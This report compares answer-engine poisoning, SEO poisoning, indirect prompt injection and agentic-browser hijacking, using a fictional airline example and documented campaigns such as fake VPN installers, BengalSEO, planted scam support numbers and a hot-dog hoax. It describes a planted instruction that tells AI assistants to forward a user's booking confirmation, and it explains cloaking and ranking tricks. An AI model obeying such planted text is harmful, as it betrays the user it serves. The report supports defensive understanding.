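# Answer-engine poisoning compared with SEO poisoning, prompt injection and the hijacking of agentic browsers

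## How planted text reaches a reader, a chatbot or an agent

An answer engine, such as ChatGPT search, Google's AI Overviews or Perplexity, searches the web and writes one answer from what it finds. In answer-engine poisoning, an attacker plants public web content so that the engine gives many users a false or biased answer. Three other attacks are closely related. In SEO poisoning (from "search engine optimization", the practice of making pages rank well), an attacker manipulates a search engine's ranking so that people find and open a harmful page. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an AI model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Attackers can also use this technique to hijack an agentic browser, which has a built-in AI agent that reads pages and acts on them for the user, often inside signed-in accounts.

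All four attacks begin with text that an attacker has put where a machine will find it, but they differ in what happens next. Suppose travellers are discussing in a public forum thread how to change a booking with Palewing, a fictional airline. An attacker posts a two-sentence comment. One sentence gives a false telephone number for Palewing's customer line. The other orders any AI assistant that reads the thread to forward the user's booking confirmation to an outside email address.

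The false number is a planted claim, which works when a person or system believes it, and the order is a planted instruction, which works when a person or system obeys it. For software, "believes" is shorthand for producing output that treats the claim as true, and "obeys" is shorthand for carrying out the instruction.

### Four routes from one page

The oldest route runs through a search engine to a person. Google's guide to how Search works divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Automated programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google's software then analyses each page and may store the result in the index, a very large database. In the serving stage, the engine picks pages that match a person's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location and language. A page can drop out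 at any stage. If the Palewing thread gets through all three, the searcher sees a link to it, and no harm follows until that person opens the thread, reads the comment and dials the number. The planted instruction has no effect here, because its only reader is a person, who has no reason to follow an instruction meant for software.

An answer engine puts a model between the search results and the person. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical design. One model breaks the user's question into simpler queries, a search engine returns ranked sources for each, a second model summarises the sources, and a third writes a response with citations. Google's advice to website owners describes a similar process, using the terms "query fan-out" and "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG). A question about fixing a weedy lawn may trigger further searches for herbicides and ways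 to prevent weeds, and the system writes its answer from the pages it retrieves. Only pages that are in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results can be used, so Google's older ranking systems still have considerable influence on the answers.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that anyone can comment on a web forum, while few people can write to a closed collection such as a company's own manuals, but that nothing guarantees that a particular page on the open web will be retrieved. Even if a page is retrieved, the model may receive only part of it, because some engines pass along whole pages and others only the short snippets that accompany search results. Exposure occurs when the planted text itself is retrieved and shown to the model during a given request. The engine may then write the false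 Palewing number into its answer, and the user can dial it without having seen the thread.

The planted instruction can do less on this route, because a plain answer engine has no booking confirmation to forward, but it can still change the answer. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) built web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these and real ones from established brands. Copilot recommended the fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% of the time when their pages contained planted instructions to the model, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The researchers had to name their own site in the query to get the pages retrieved, so the figures measure the attack's effect after retrieval, not how often the pages would be retrieved.

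On the third route the reader is a private agent, an AI assistant that works for one person or organisation and can read their data or use their tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop inside such a system. The software keeps a context, which is all the text the model works from. It starts with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the user's request. The model then either answers or calls a tool, such as an email search or a web search. The software adds whatever the tool returns to the context and runs the model again, until the task is done. If a Palewing customer asks an assistant to find a booking and look up how to change it, the confirmation email and the forum thread end up in the same context. If the assistant can also send email, it could then follow the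 planted instruction and forward the confirmation.

A browser agent runs a similar loop on live pages. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent receives an observation of the page and returns an action, which changes the page and produces the next observation. The actions are clicks and keystrokes. The observation may be a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers also supply to screen readers. These can contain text that the user cannot see. A browser ordinarily keeps one site's code from reading another site's data, a rule called the same-origin policy, but an agent that moves between tabs as its user would can carry information from one site to another.

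### Instructions and data in one stream

The planted instruction can work on the last three routes because a language model processes its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to this design, in which every token passes through the same mechanism, whether it came from the user, a retrieved document or an attacker.

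SQL injection is a related flaw in older software that programmers have largely fixed. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written website runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never run the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that no equivalent exists for language models, which only predict the next token from the text so far. The article gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that line as an instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

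Developers use tags to label parts of a model's context, such as the user's words or a tool's output. Training models to take these tags into account makes attacks succeed less often but does not prevent them all. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that, in tests on four model architectures, the style of a passage had more influence than its tags on how the model internally represented the passage's source. A model can therefore mistake text that sounds like a user's command for a real one, even when the text is tagged as part of a web page.

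Choi and colleagues put the matter in a short formula. Write the model's output as LLM(*I*, *D*), where *I* stands for the instructions and *D* for the data, and let *A* be text that the attacker has managed to add to the data. A planted instruction succeeds when

LLM(*I*, *D* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *D*),

that is, when the output is almost what it would have been had the attacker's words stood among the instructions from the start.

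A planted claim can mislead even a model that separates instructions from data perfectly. The answer engine that repeats the false Palewing number has treated the thread as data, as its designers intended, and has done what the user asked. Nestaas and colleagues observe that an attacker who wants a product recommended only has to persuade the model that it is the best one, while the model still follows the user's request.

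Some attacks are harder to classify. Choi and colleagues also describe text disguised as trustworthy data, such as an email formatted so that the model sees a second message from a colleague in its body. The agent keeps to the user's task but works from a forged record. By the test used here, that is a planted claim, although it concerns the agent's own information rather than the outside world.

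### Where the terms come from

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that web spammers were putting white words on white backgrounds 25 years ago so that search engines would count words visitors could not see. The trick also suits prompt injection, because under the definition in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the software-security group OWASP, the model only has to parse the text, and a human need not be able to read it.

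According to ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, Jon Cefalu reported the first prompt injection vulnerability to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. Riley Goodside later showed that GPT-3 would abandon a request to translate a passage into French if the passage told it to write something else. The next day, in September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, and wished for an equivalent of the parameterised query. In an update seven months later, Willison judged that such an equivalent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

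Goodside's example was direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model is the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves instructions in material that the system will later retrieve. It showed that invisible text on a web page open in Microsoft's Edge browser could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that a third party mounts an indirect attack and that the system's own user is often the one harmed.

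Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. It started as a service to honest publishers. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the name and tested rewriting methods on a benchmark of 10,000 queries. Adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page raised its visibility in the answers by up to 40%. One of their measures of visibility is the share of an answer's words in sentences that cite the page, with more weight for sentences near the top. This measure doesn't depend on whether an added statistic is true, so anyone who wants to spread a false claim can use the same methods.

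Usage has not settled since. Underhill (2026), in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers*, uses "GEO poisoning" for roughly what this report calls answer-engine poisoning. Marketers use the looser phrase "AI poisoning". In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, it covers bad-faith reviews and misinformation that one brand spreads about another in the hope that a chatbot will repeat them. Security researchers sometimes use one word for both planted instructions and planted false information. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026), in its experiments, counts an appended instruction to the model as "poisoning", along with swapped names and altered numbers.

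### Victim, blast radius and required user action

Attacks that share so much vocabulary can be compared on three measures. One is the victim, meaning whoever bears the harm. An attack can have more than one victim. When a caller reads out card details on the fake Palewing line, the caller loses money and the airline loses business.

Blast radius is how many people one planted text can harm before someone removes it, and how much each of them can lose. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to estimate the number of people. They define a page's recurrence as the fraction of related questions for which a system retrieves it. If an answer engine retrieves the Palewing thread for six out of ten differently worded questions about changing a booking, the thread's recurrence is 0.6. Even when the engine retrieves a page, it may ignore the planted comment or rank the page too low to use. How much each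 person can lose depends on what the system can access. David C advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. For a plain answer engine that is a misleading answer, but for an assistant with access to a mailbox it could be the exposure of the mailbox's contents.

Required user action is anything the victim must do, once the text is in place, for the harm to occur. Greshake and colleagues sorted injections by how they are delivered. In passive delivery, the text sits on a page until a system retrieves it. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for example in an email that an assistant will process. In user-driven delivery, the attacker tricks people into pasting the text into a chatbot. How much the victim must do varies even within passive delivery. The Edge sidebar attack required the user to open the malicious page, while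 the camera pages of Nestaas and colleagues only had to appear in a search that the model ran.

### Poisoned training data and unprompted errors

Two other problems can produce the same wrong answer. The first is the poisoning of training data, where an attacker inserts material into the text from which a developer builds the model. NIST distinguishes the ability to do this from the ability to control resources that a finished model consults while running. Some training sets, for example, are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Once a model has been trained on the planted material, the effect is in its parameters, and deleting the page does not undo it. By contrast, once the forum deletes a retrieved comment and search indexes update, later searches should stop returning it, though copies may survive elsewhere. The same Palewing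 thread could in principle cause both problems, because developers also train models on public web pages, but the remedies are different.

The other problem is that models make mistakes without being attacked. They make up facts, and Greshake and colleagues noted that early search chatbots misreported their sources and even cited one another's mistakes. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, an idea that Zhang and colleagues trace to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke was retrieved from a public forum and repeated in an answer, as a planted claim would be, but its writer was not trying to deceive a machine. A false phone number in an AI answer therefore does not prove poisoning unless someone finds the source text and has reason to think an attacker planted it.

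## Fake software downloads in search results

People who need a program often type its name into a search engine and download it from one of the first results. In the most common form of SEO poisoning, attackers get a copy of the vendor's download page into those results. The copy is a planted claim that can reach visitors without an AI model.

### Storm-2561 and the fake VPN clients

In March 2026 Microsoft described a campaign by a criminal group it tracks as Storm-2561. The group targeted people looking for a virtual private network (VPN) client, the program employees use to connect to their employer's internal network from outside. A stolen VPN password can let an attacker connect the same way.

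The victim searches for a phrase such as "Pulse Secure client", the name of a VPN product now owned by Ivanti. One of the top results leads to an imitation of the vendor's website. The fake site's download button fetches a ZIP file from GitHub, a code-hosting service. The ZIP file contains an installer that puts a fake client and two malicious software libraries into a folder much like the one the real client uses. One of the libraries is a variant of Hyrax, a program that steals sign-in details.

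The installer carried a valid digital signature in the name of Taiyuan Lihua Near Information Technology. A signature identifies the certificate holder, but it doesn't show that the program is harmless. Windows warns users about unsigned code by default, so the signature prevented that warning. According to Microsoft, it may also have got the installer past company rules that allow only signed programs.

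Once running, the fake client shows a sign-in window that closely resembles the real one and sends whatever the user types to the attackers' server. It also copies the VPN settings saved on the computer. It then displays an installation error with instructions to download the genuine client, and sometimes opens the vendor's real website in the browser. A user who follows the instructions ends up with a working VPN and no sign of the theft, and will probably blame the first failure on a technical fault.

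The victim has to do five things: search, open the result, download the file, run the installer and type a password. Once the installer has run, the attackers can read the saved settings, even if the victim never types a password. *Search, Click, Steal* (Ashara, Kadam and Wylie, 2025), an analysis for the security company Zscaler, describes an earlier fake Ivanti client that read the address of the employer's VPN server from those settings. The paper mentions no sign-in window.

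Other versions of the attack required fewer steps from the victim. In *Ongoing Widespread Credential Harvesting Campaign Targets VPN Providers*, published in January 2026, WatchGuard, one of the impersonated vendors, reported finding the same signature and some of the same servers that Microsoft later listed. On fake pages for two other vendors, F5 and Fortinet, the download button opened a sign-in window within the web page, so the victim had nothing to install. A fake SonicWall page opened its window automatically a few seconds after the visitor arrived, so the victim only had to search, open the result and type a password. On the Fortinet and SonicWall pages, the first sign-in attempt sent the password to the attackers and the next one delivered the genuine software.

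### How a fake page reaches the top

Microsoft reports that Storm-2561 pushed its pages up the rankings but does not explain how. MITRE ATT&CK's *Stage Capabilities* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes the usual methods. Search engines judge a page partly by its words and partly by links from other sites, and attackers can manipulate both. They fill pages with phrases their intended victims are likely to search for, sometimes as hidden text, and may do this on legitimate websites they have broken into. They also buy links to their pages or plant them on other people's sites.

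The DFIR Report, a group of incident investigators, described one such operation in detail in *BengalSEO Part 1* (August 2026). The investigators call the operation BengalSEO and trace it, with high confidence, to a group of people and IT companies in Rajasthan, India. It has run since at least 2015, and one of the companies openly sells search optimization to ordinary clients. Its pages imitate the support and activation pages of tax software, antivirus programs, games, streaming services and payment cards. They lead either to malware or to the phone number of a fraudulent support line.

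BengalSEO's accounts post links in forums and under blog articles, and one page had 1,900 such links pointing to it. These forums and comment sections are user-generated content (UGC), meaning pages that members of the public can write on, like the forum thread in the Palewing example. But the BengalSEO comments work if a crawler finds the links and the ranking software counts them in the page's favour, even if they don't persuade anyone who reads them.

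The operators also build many pages on free hosting services such as GitHub's and Google's. The DFIR Report saw these pages at the top of the results more often than the operators' other pages. Its investigators think this is probably because search engines treat the platforms as reputable. Many pages contain keywords in code that visitors do not see. The operators also register pages with Google's and Bing's dashboards for site owners, which probably let them get pages indexed faster, see which searches bring visitors and learn when a search engine has flagged a page as malicious.

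BengalSEO copies one page hundreds of times, which risks a penalty because search engines mark down duplicate content. To make identical guides look different to crawlers, it uses a script that rearranges the sections of a page every month. Another script tries to load hundreds of invisible, keyword-filled links from a separate server. The browser's security rules often blocked this second script in the investigators' tests, but the operators had left it in their template. Finding a technique in a page's code is therefore weak evidence that it works. The investigation shows what the pages contained and that some ranked highly, but it doesn't measure how much each method contributed.

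Some additions are meant to attract searchers as well as improve a site's ranking. In March 2026, *ASYNCing Feeling*, by Glue, Ashmore and colleagues for the security companies NCC Group and Fox-IT, examined fake download sites for free programs such as VLC Media Player. The sites' code contained invented user ratings, in a format that search engines can display as stars beside a result. It also had tags for several languages, and one site included Chinese keywords to attract people searching in Mandarin.

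### Cloaking and traffic filtering

A fake page has to look harmless to crawlers and investigators but still deliver malware to victims. Attackers do this by cloaking, or showing different pages to different visitors. MITRE ATT&CK lists several signals attackers use to tell visitors apart, including browser type, language settings and mouse movements.

The fake Ivanti site that Ashara and colleagues studied used the referrer, which browsers send to show where a visitor came from, to decide which page to display. Visitors from Bing saw a download button, while anyone who entered the address directly saw a harmless page without one. A security analyst who received the address in a complaint and opened it directly could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

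A more elaborate version is a traffic distribution system, a chain of servers that sorts visitors and sends them to different destinations. When someone clicks the button on a BengalSEO page, the browser opens an intermediate site and passes it a code identifying the original page. The intermediate site presents a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from automated programs, and records technical details of the browser. Visitors who pass reach the malicious download or the fraudulent phone number. The DFIR Report found that visitors who fail see an almost identical final page, but its button leads to the genuine service.

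Fake download sites can use filtering to deceive even careful visitors. In *Impersonation, Click Hijacking, and TDS*, Bukhteyev (2026) investigated more than 100 lookalike software sites for the security company Check Point. Hovering over the download button on these sites could show the real project's address, but a script intercepted the first click and sent the browser elsewhere. Later clicks could lead to the real address, and repeated attempts from the same internet connection often produced harmless software, such as the Opera browser, so a victim who went back to check might find nothing suspicious.

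Bukhteyev judges that the people who built these sites mainly collected and sold traffic, and that malware distributors were among those who received it. If so, the person who gets a fake page into the search results may have no direct part in what the visitor downloads.

### The GPU-mining campaign and links from chatbots

In May 2026 Microsoft reported a campaign whose fake sites appeared in search results and, apparently, in chatbot answers. The attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by making a computer perform large numbers of calculations. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this well, so the attackers imitated programs that owners of powerful graphics cards tend to use, such as CrystalDiskInfo, HWMonitor and FurMark. Microsoft linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign since March 2026.

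The download is a ZIP file containing the genuine program and a malicious library. When the user starts the program, it loads the library from its own folder, a trick known as DLL sideloading. The library silently installs ScreenConnect, a legitimate tool that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. The attackers use ScreenConnect to install the mining software, which stops when the user is active or the graphics card is busy, so a person playing a game is unlikely to notice a slowdown. They could later use the same remote access to steal data or install ransomware.

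The victim searches, opens a result, downloads the file and runs it, without having to type a password. The ZIP contains the real program the victim wanted, so the attacker doesn't have to explain a failed installation.

A user can ask a chatbot where to download a program and get an answer containing a link. In a list of search results, the genuine site may appear just below the fake one, so the user can compare the addresses. A chatbot may recommend a single link, so the user doesn't choose among sources. Some people may check such a link less carefully, though Microsoft did not measure this. As with a search result, the user still has to open the site, download the file and run it before the computer can be harmed.

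The evidence for the chatbot route is weaker than for the search route. Microsoft says that in April 2026 it saw reports that chatbots may have directed users to the malicious domains. It also looked at records from VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and addresses, and found metadata listing chatbot conversations as a possible source of visits. Microsoft reproduces one chatbot answer containing such links, but calls it illustrative and says it does not indicate a systemic problem with any particular service.

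One of the user reports is public. TechSpot recounts a Reddit post by someone who said their computer became infected after ChatGPT gave them the wrong address for CrystalDiskMark, a disk-testing program. The address ended in .io instead of .info. A site with that name and ending appears in Kaspersky's *The SOC Files*, a July 2026 investigation of more than 90 domains linked to fake software. One of the download servers in that investigation also appears in Microsoft's account of linked campaigns. These findings make the Reddit story more credible because the address did belong to a malicious network, but they don't confirm that ChatGPT gave it.

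WatchGuard's researchers saw something similar when they searched Bing for "watchguard vpn". Microsoft Copilot's answer included one of the lookalike sites, although that site was not yet sending visitors to a fake download. The researchers also found a cloaking script that checked where visitors came from before redirecting them. Its list of accepted sources included ChatGPT and Copilot, as well as Google, Bing and other search engines. The attackers were therefore prepared for visitors from chatbots by January 2026, whether or not they had done anything to make chatbots recommend their sites.

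None of this shows how the links got into the answers, so it does not prove answer-engine poisoning. A chatbot that searches the web may have retrieved a fake page because it ranked well. The model may also have learned the address in training. This is less likely for the sites Kaspersky lists, because the attackers registered the ones imitating free software only between October 2025 and March 2026. Or the model may have made up a plausible address that the attackers happened to own, as chatbots sometimes give out false phone numbers.

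Later accounts leave out the uncertainty. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that criminals manipulated the chatbots' responses. Microsoft's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some chatbot answers probably led people to the malicious sites.

### Searchers, employers and vendors

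The mining campaign harms the searcher most directly, by using their electricity and computing power. Related malware can cause greater losses. In the cases that Glue and colleagues examined, attackers used ScreenConnect to install a remote-control program with an added "clipper", a component for diverting cryptocurrency payments.

When attackers steal a VPN password, most of the potential loss falls on the employer. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* describes one such intrusion from July 2025. An employee searched Bing for ManageEngine OpManager, a network monitoring program, downloaded an installer from a lookalike site and moved it to a shared folder. An IT administrator, who may never have seen the search result, ran the installer there and let the attackers in. They created new administrator accounts, copied more than 75 gigabytes of data and launched the Akira ransomware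 about 44 hours after they first got in.

It is uncertain whether Storm-2561 was behind this intrusion. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the 2025 campaign that included it to the same group. The DFIR Report is more cautious, calling that campaign and the fake Ivanti sites "potentially related" because they shared a server but used different malware and signing companies. WatchGuard also suspects that the stolen passwords end up with ransomware gangs, but says it has no direct evidence. The July 2025 case shows how much an employer can lose to a poisoned search result, but it does not establish what Storm-2561 did with the passwords it stole.

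The impersonated vendor is also a victim, although nobody has broken into its systems. WatchGuard found domains set up to impersonate products from 15 vendors and software projects, and attackers were already stealing from customers of five of them. A customer who sees the false error message may well blame the vendor's software. The vendor can do little to prevent this because, according to MITRE ATT&CK, SEO poisoning takes place outside the systems a company controls, so ordinary preventive measures do not stop it.

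It is harder to say how many people one fake page harms. The page can reach anyone who types the right words for as long as it ranks, but Microsoft gives no number of victims for either Storm-2561 or the mining campaign. Both sets of attackers chose lures to attract a limited group, employees with VPN access in one case and owners of expensive graphics cards in the other. They seem to have cared more about the value of each victim than about the number of victims.

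### What stopped the downloads, and what did not

By the time Microsoft published its report, the GitHub repositories that held Storm-2561's ZIP files were offline, and the issuer had revoked the certificate used to sign its installers. This broke the download links and made existing installers look less trustworthy to Windows, but it didn't protect passwords the group had already collected. For those, WatchGuard recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

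Microsoft says its Defender security software detected and blocked activity from the mining campaign, and that customers who had switched on certain protective rules could stop the attack early. This protects computers running Defender but leaves the fake pages in place. Kaspersky believes the related network paused at the end of March 2026, based on when the attackers registered their control servers, but many of its pages were still reachable through search engines in July. Glue and colleagues, who investigated part of the network, found that its sites created a new random link for every click, so defenders had to block the whole domain rather than individual download links.

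BengalSEO suffered a larger single loss shortly after the end of February 2026, when a hosting company suspended the owner of one of its domains and all 411 subdomains went offline. The operators had apparently set these up as spare addresses for their intermediate sites. The operation's staff regularly edit their pages to swap in new intermediate sites, and sometimes link to the genuine services for a while to avoid detection. The DFIR Report found them still posting links in forums in June.

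## False phone numbers and invented facts in AI answers

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had agreed to appear. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking as fact.

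Germain describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a podcast interview. Lily Ray, a search optimization specialist, had told him that the problem was widespread. He mentions no hidden instructions, so the article seems to have been just a planted claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says the work took about 20 minutes. Google's Gemini copied the page almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, either because it was more discerning or slower to pick up the page.

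The engines almost certainly found the article through live search when somebody asked about hot dogs, because its claims appeared in their answers within a day and developers take far longer than that to train and release a model. Gizmodo instead says that AI companies feed new web pages into their models without checking them, which sounds like poisoned training data.

When Gizmodo later put the question to Google, the AI Overview said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. By then Germain had explained the hoax on the BBC's website, so the engines could retrieve a correction and the companies had a reason to step in. The new answers therefore don't show that the companies had fixed the underlying problem. Germain had also written a page about traffic police who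 are good at Hula-Hooping, and when the podcast's host searched for it during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of his invented officers.

Companies were already getting similar results on more serious subjects. Germain found AI answers repeating a cannabis brand's false statement that its gummies have no side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies. A press release is ordinary advertising, even if an engine presents it as neutral advice. The gummies claim is closer to poisoning because it is false and could hurt someone who relies on it.

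### Retrieval and generation

Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, set out two conditions that planted content must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the search engine has to rank the page among the top results it returns for the question. Under the generation condition, the model has to use the content and reflect it in the answer. For one planted page and one type of question, this can be written as

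P(claim reaches the answer) = P(page retrieved) × P(claim used | page retrieved).

If an answer engine retrieves the Palewing thread for 60% of questions about changing a booking and repeats the false number in half of those cases, 30% of its answers to those questions give customers the fraudster's number. The links and keywords that BengalSEO's operators use are meant to make engines retrieve a page more often, and the quotations and statistics that Aggarwal and colleagues added to pages can make engines repeat a retrieved page's content more often.

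Germain chose a topic that made both conditions easy to meet. Google's search-trend data showed no measurable interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, so his page had almost no competition for the top results. No other source contradicted the page once an engine had retrieved it.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool continued to name Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several other pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was untrue. This is one anecdote with several possible explanations, but if he is right, debunking a false claim can help keep it in AI answers.

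Mochizuki and colleagues review experiments with similar results. When researchers gave retrieval systems conflicting documents, the systems tended to favour the claim that more documents supported, but the other claim could still appear in the answer. Good sources therefore make poisoning harder but do not rule it out.

This is why questions with few good sources are the easiest to poison. People who study propaganda call this shortage of sources a "data void". Germain contrasts a question about Plato's main ideas, on which many pages agree, with questions about products, recent news or a local restaurant. An engine may find only a handful of pages on these topics, and the people who wrote them may have something to sell.

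The Indian food delivery company Swiggy is an extreme case. It has no customer phone line and says so on its website, so only false pages can supply a number for one. Tech Edition (2025) found that Google's AI Mode gave phone numbers for Swiggy, along with the information that the company handles problems mainly through its app.

Support numbers also suit attackers because a question asking for one has a single short answer. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that Mochizuki and colleagues describe, targets questions of this kind, such as who runs a particular company. An attacker who plants a false number has to change only that detail, and the rest of the answer can be accurate.

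### Who can write the pages that engines cite

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) measured how often answer engines' responses to political questions rely on pages that an outsider could have written. They wrote 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five US parties, such as whether a party puts limiting government debt ahead of investing in growth. On September 4, 2025, they asked search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every question five times each, collecting 4,200 answers.

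The researchers sorted the cited sources by how hard it is to publish on them. Low-barrier sources are sites where users or owners can publish freely, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. News organisations and companies have a medium barrier, and universities and governments have a high one. The researchers counted the websites of the party in question and of its rivals separately.

Google's Gemini relied on low-barrier sources more than the other two models did. They made up 30.9% of its citations on US questions and 19.9% on Japanese ones, compared with 7.2% on Japanese questions for OpenAI's model. Of these results, only Gemini's US figure is close to the general figure of about 30% that the paper's introduction gives. The party's own website supplied 61% to 63% of each model's citations on Japanese questions. On US questions, it supplied 43.9% for OpenAI's model, 28.1% for Anthropic's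 Claude and 27.0% for Gemini.

The researchers did not plant anything, so these shares are not success rates for an attack. The shares may also overstate what one attacker could do, because an attacker can start a blog or post on Reddit but cannot edit someone else's blog. An engine can cite a page and take little from it. When the researchers compared sentences in the answers with sentences in the cited pages, low-barrier pages tended to match less closely than official ones.

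Mochizuki and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3,861 answers about 13 parties to look for the cause. When an answer cited few of a party's own pages, the search results behind it also tended to contain few of them and more low-barrier pages. This suggests that the weakness comes mainly from the search step rather than from how the model chooses among the results. Telling the engine about the user's political views and knowledge made little difference.

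Answers about ruling parties relied more on low-barrier sources than answers about opposition parties did, which complicates the idea of a data void because ruling parties are well known. The 2025 study suggests this may be because other people write so much about major parties that the parties' own pages make up a smaller share of what is available. A question may therefore be easy to poison because reliable pages are scarce, or because many other pages crowd them out of the results.

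### Planted customer-support numbers

Criminals have used the same weakness to send people to fraudulent call centres. ZeroFox, a security company, reported in July 2025 that it was seeing more SEO poisoning campaigns that exploited AI models. In one version, attackers put false support numbers into PDF files on university websites. ZeroFox notes that addresses ending in .edu and .gov make the content look credible to people and machines.

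In December 2025 another security company, Aurascape, described phone numbers planted on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube video descriptions and Yelp reviews. Its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number and received a scam call centre's number, labelled as the airline's hotline. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* identifies the assistant as Perplexity. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews also gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates.

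There is strong evidence here that scammers planted the numbers deliberately. A model might make up a phone number, but it is unlikely to make up the same one for two competing airlines and have it match a working scam line. The researchers also found the kinds of pages the numbers came from. Aurascape's claim to have discovered the first real campaign of this type, repeated in iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’*, is weaker because ZeroFox's report came out five months earlier.

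The largest campaign described so far is Dark Sourcery, which researchers at Vigilance Security made public in September 2026. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, the researchers detected attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Citi. Thousands of new posts appeared every day. The attackers wrote some phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters, which got past filters but were still readable to the AI systems.

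Ariel Simon, Vigilance's head of research, told the trade publication Dark Reading that the attackers used reputable university and institutional sites together with forums, social networks and reviews, according to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*. This mix fits the two conditions, since a page on a respected site may rank better and the model may treat a number as confirmed if it appears in several unrelated places. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) suggests that attackers prefer low-profile sites. The two accounts are compatible, because a well-known university's website can contain many neglected pages.

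Vigilance's figure of 374 is the company's own count of brands that attackers targeted. It doesn't show for how many of them an engine gave out a false number. OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The documented examples the researchers had supplied are enough to show that the attack can work, but measuring how often it works would take repeated tests of the same questions.

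### Evidence of losses

There is much more evidence of planted numbers than of money lost to them. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the Dark Sourcery researchers called some of the numbers. The people who answered offered to help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to payment card details. Globes describes call centres that performed the service a caller wanted but charged far more than the official price, so some callers may never realise they were cheated. Kurir adds that nobody knows how many people have fallen for the campaign.

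A few individual cases have become public. Frank on Fraud describes a named victim who called a number that Google's AI had given for a cruise shuttle. The scammers then charged the victim's card. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) says that victims reported financial losses and unauthorised charges after calling numbers in AI Overviews. Like the OECD entry on the mining campaign, this entry was generated by AI from news coverage, so it adds little to the reports it summarises.

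Other cases fit the pattern, but the role of AI in them is unproven. Tech Edition mentions a 65-year-old man who lost more than US$3,000 after searching Google for "Swiggy call centre", but it does not establish that an AI answer gave him the number. He may have found it in ordinary search results, where fraudsters were placing false helplines long before answer engines existed.

### Wrong numbers and shops that nobody planted

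AI systems can also give users false numbers when no attacker is involved. For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked several AI systems for companies' phone numbers and counted a number as incorrect if it did not match the one on the brand's own page. Some of the mismatched numbers may have been old or belonged to another department. The systems hardly ever declined to answer. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave a number 99% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 97% of the time. Because errors are this common, a wrong number alone is poor evidence of poisoning.

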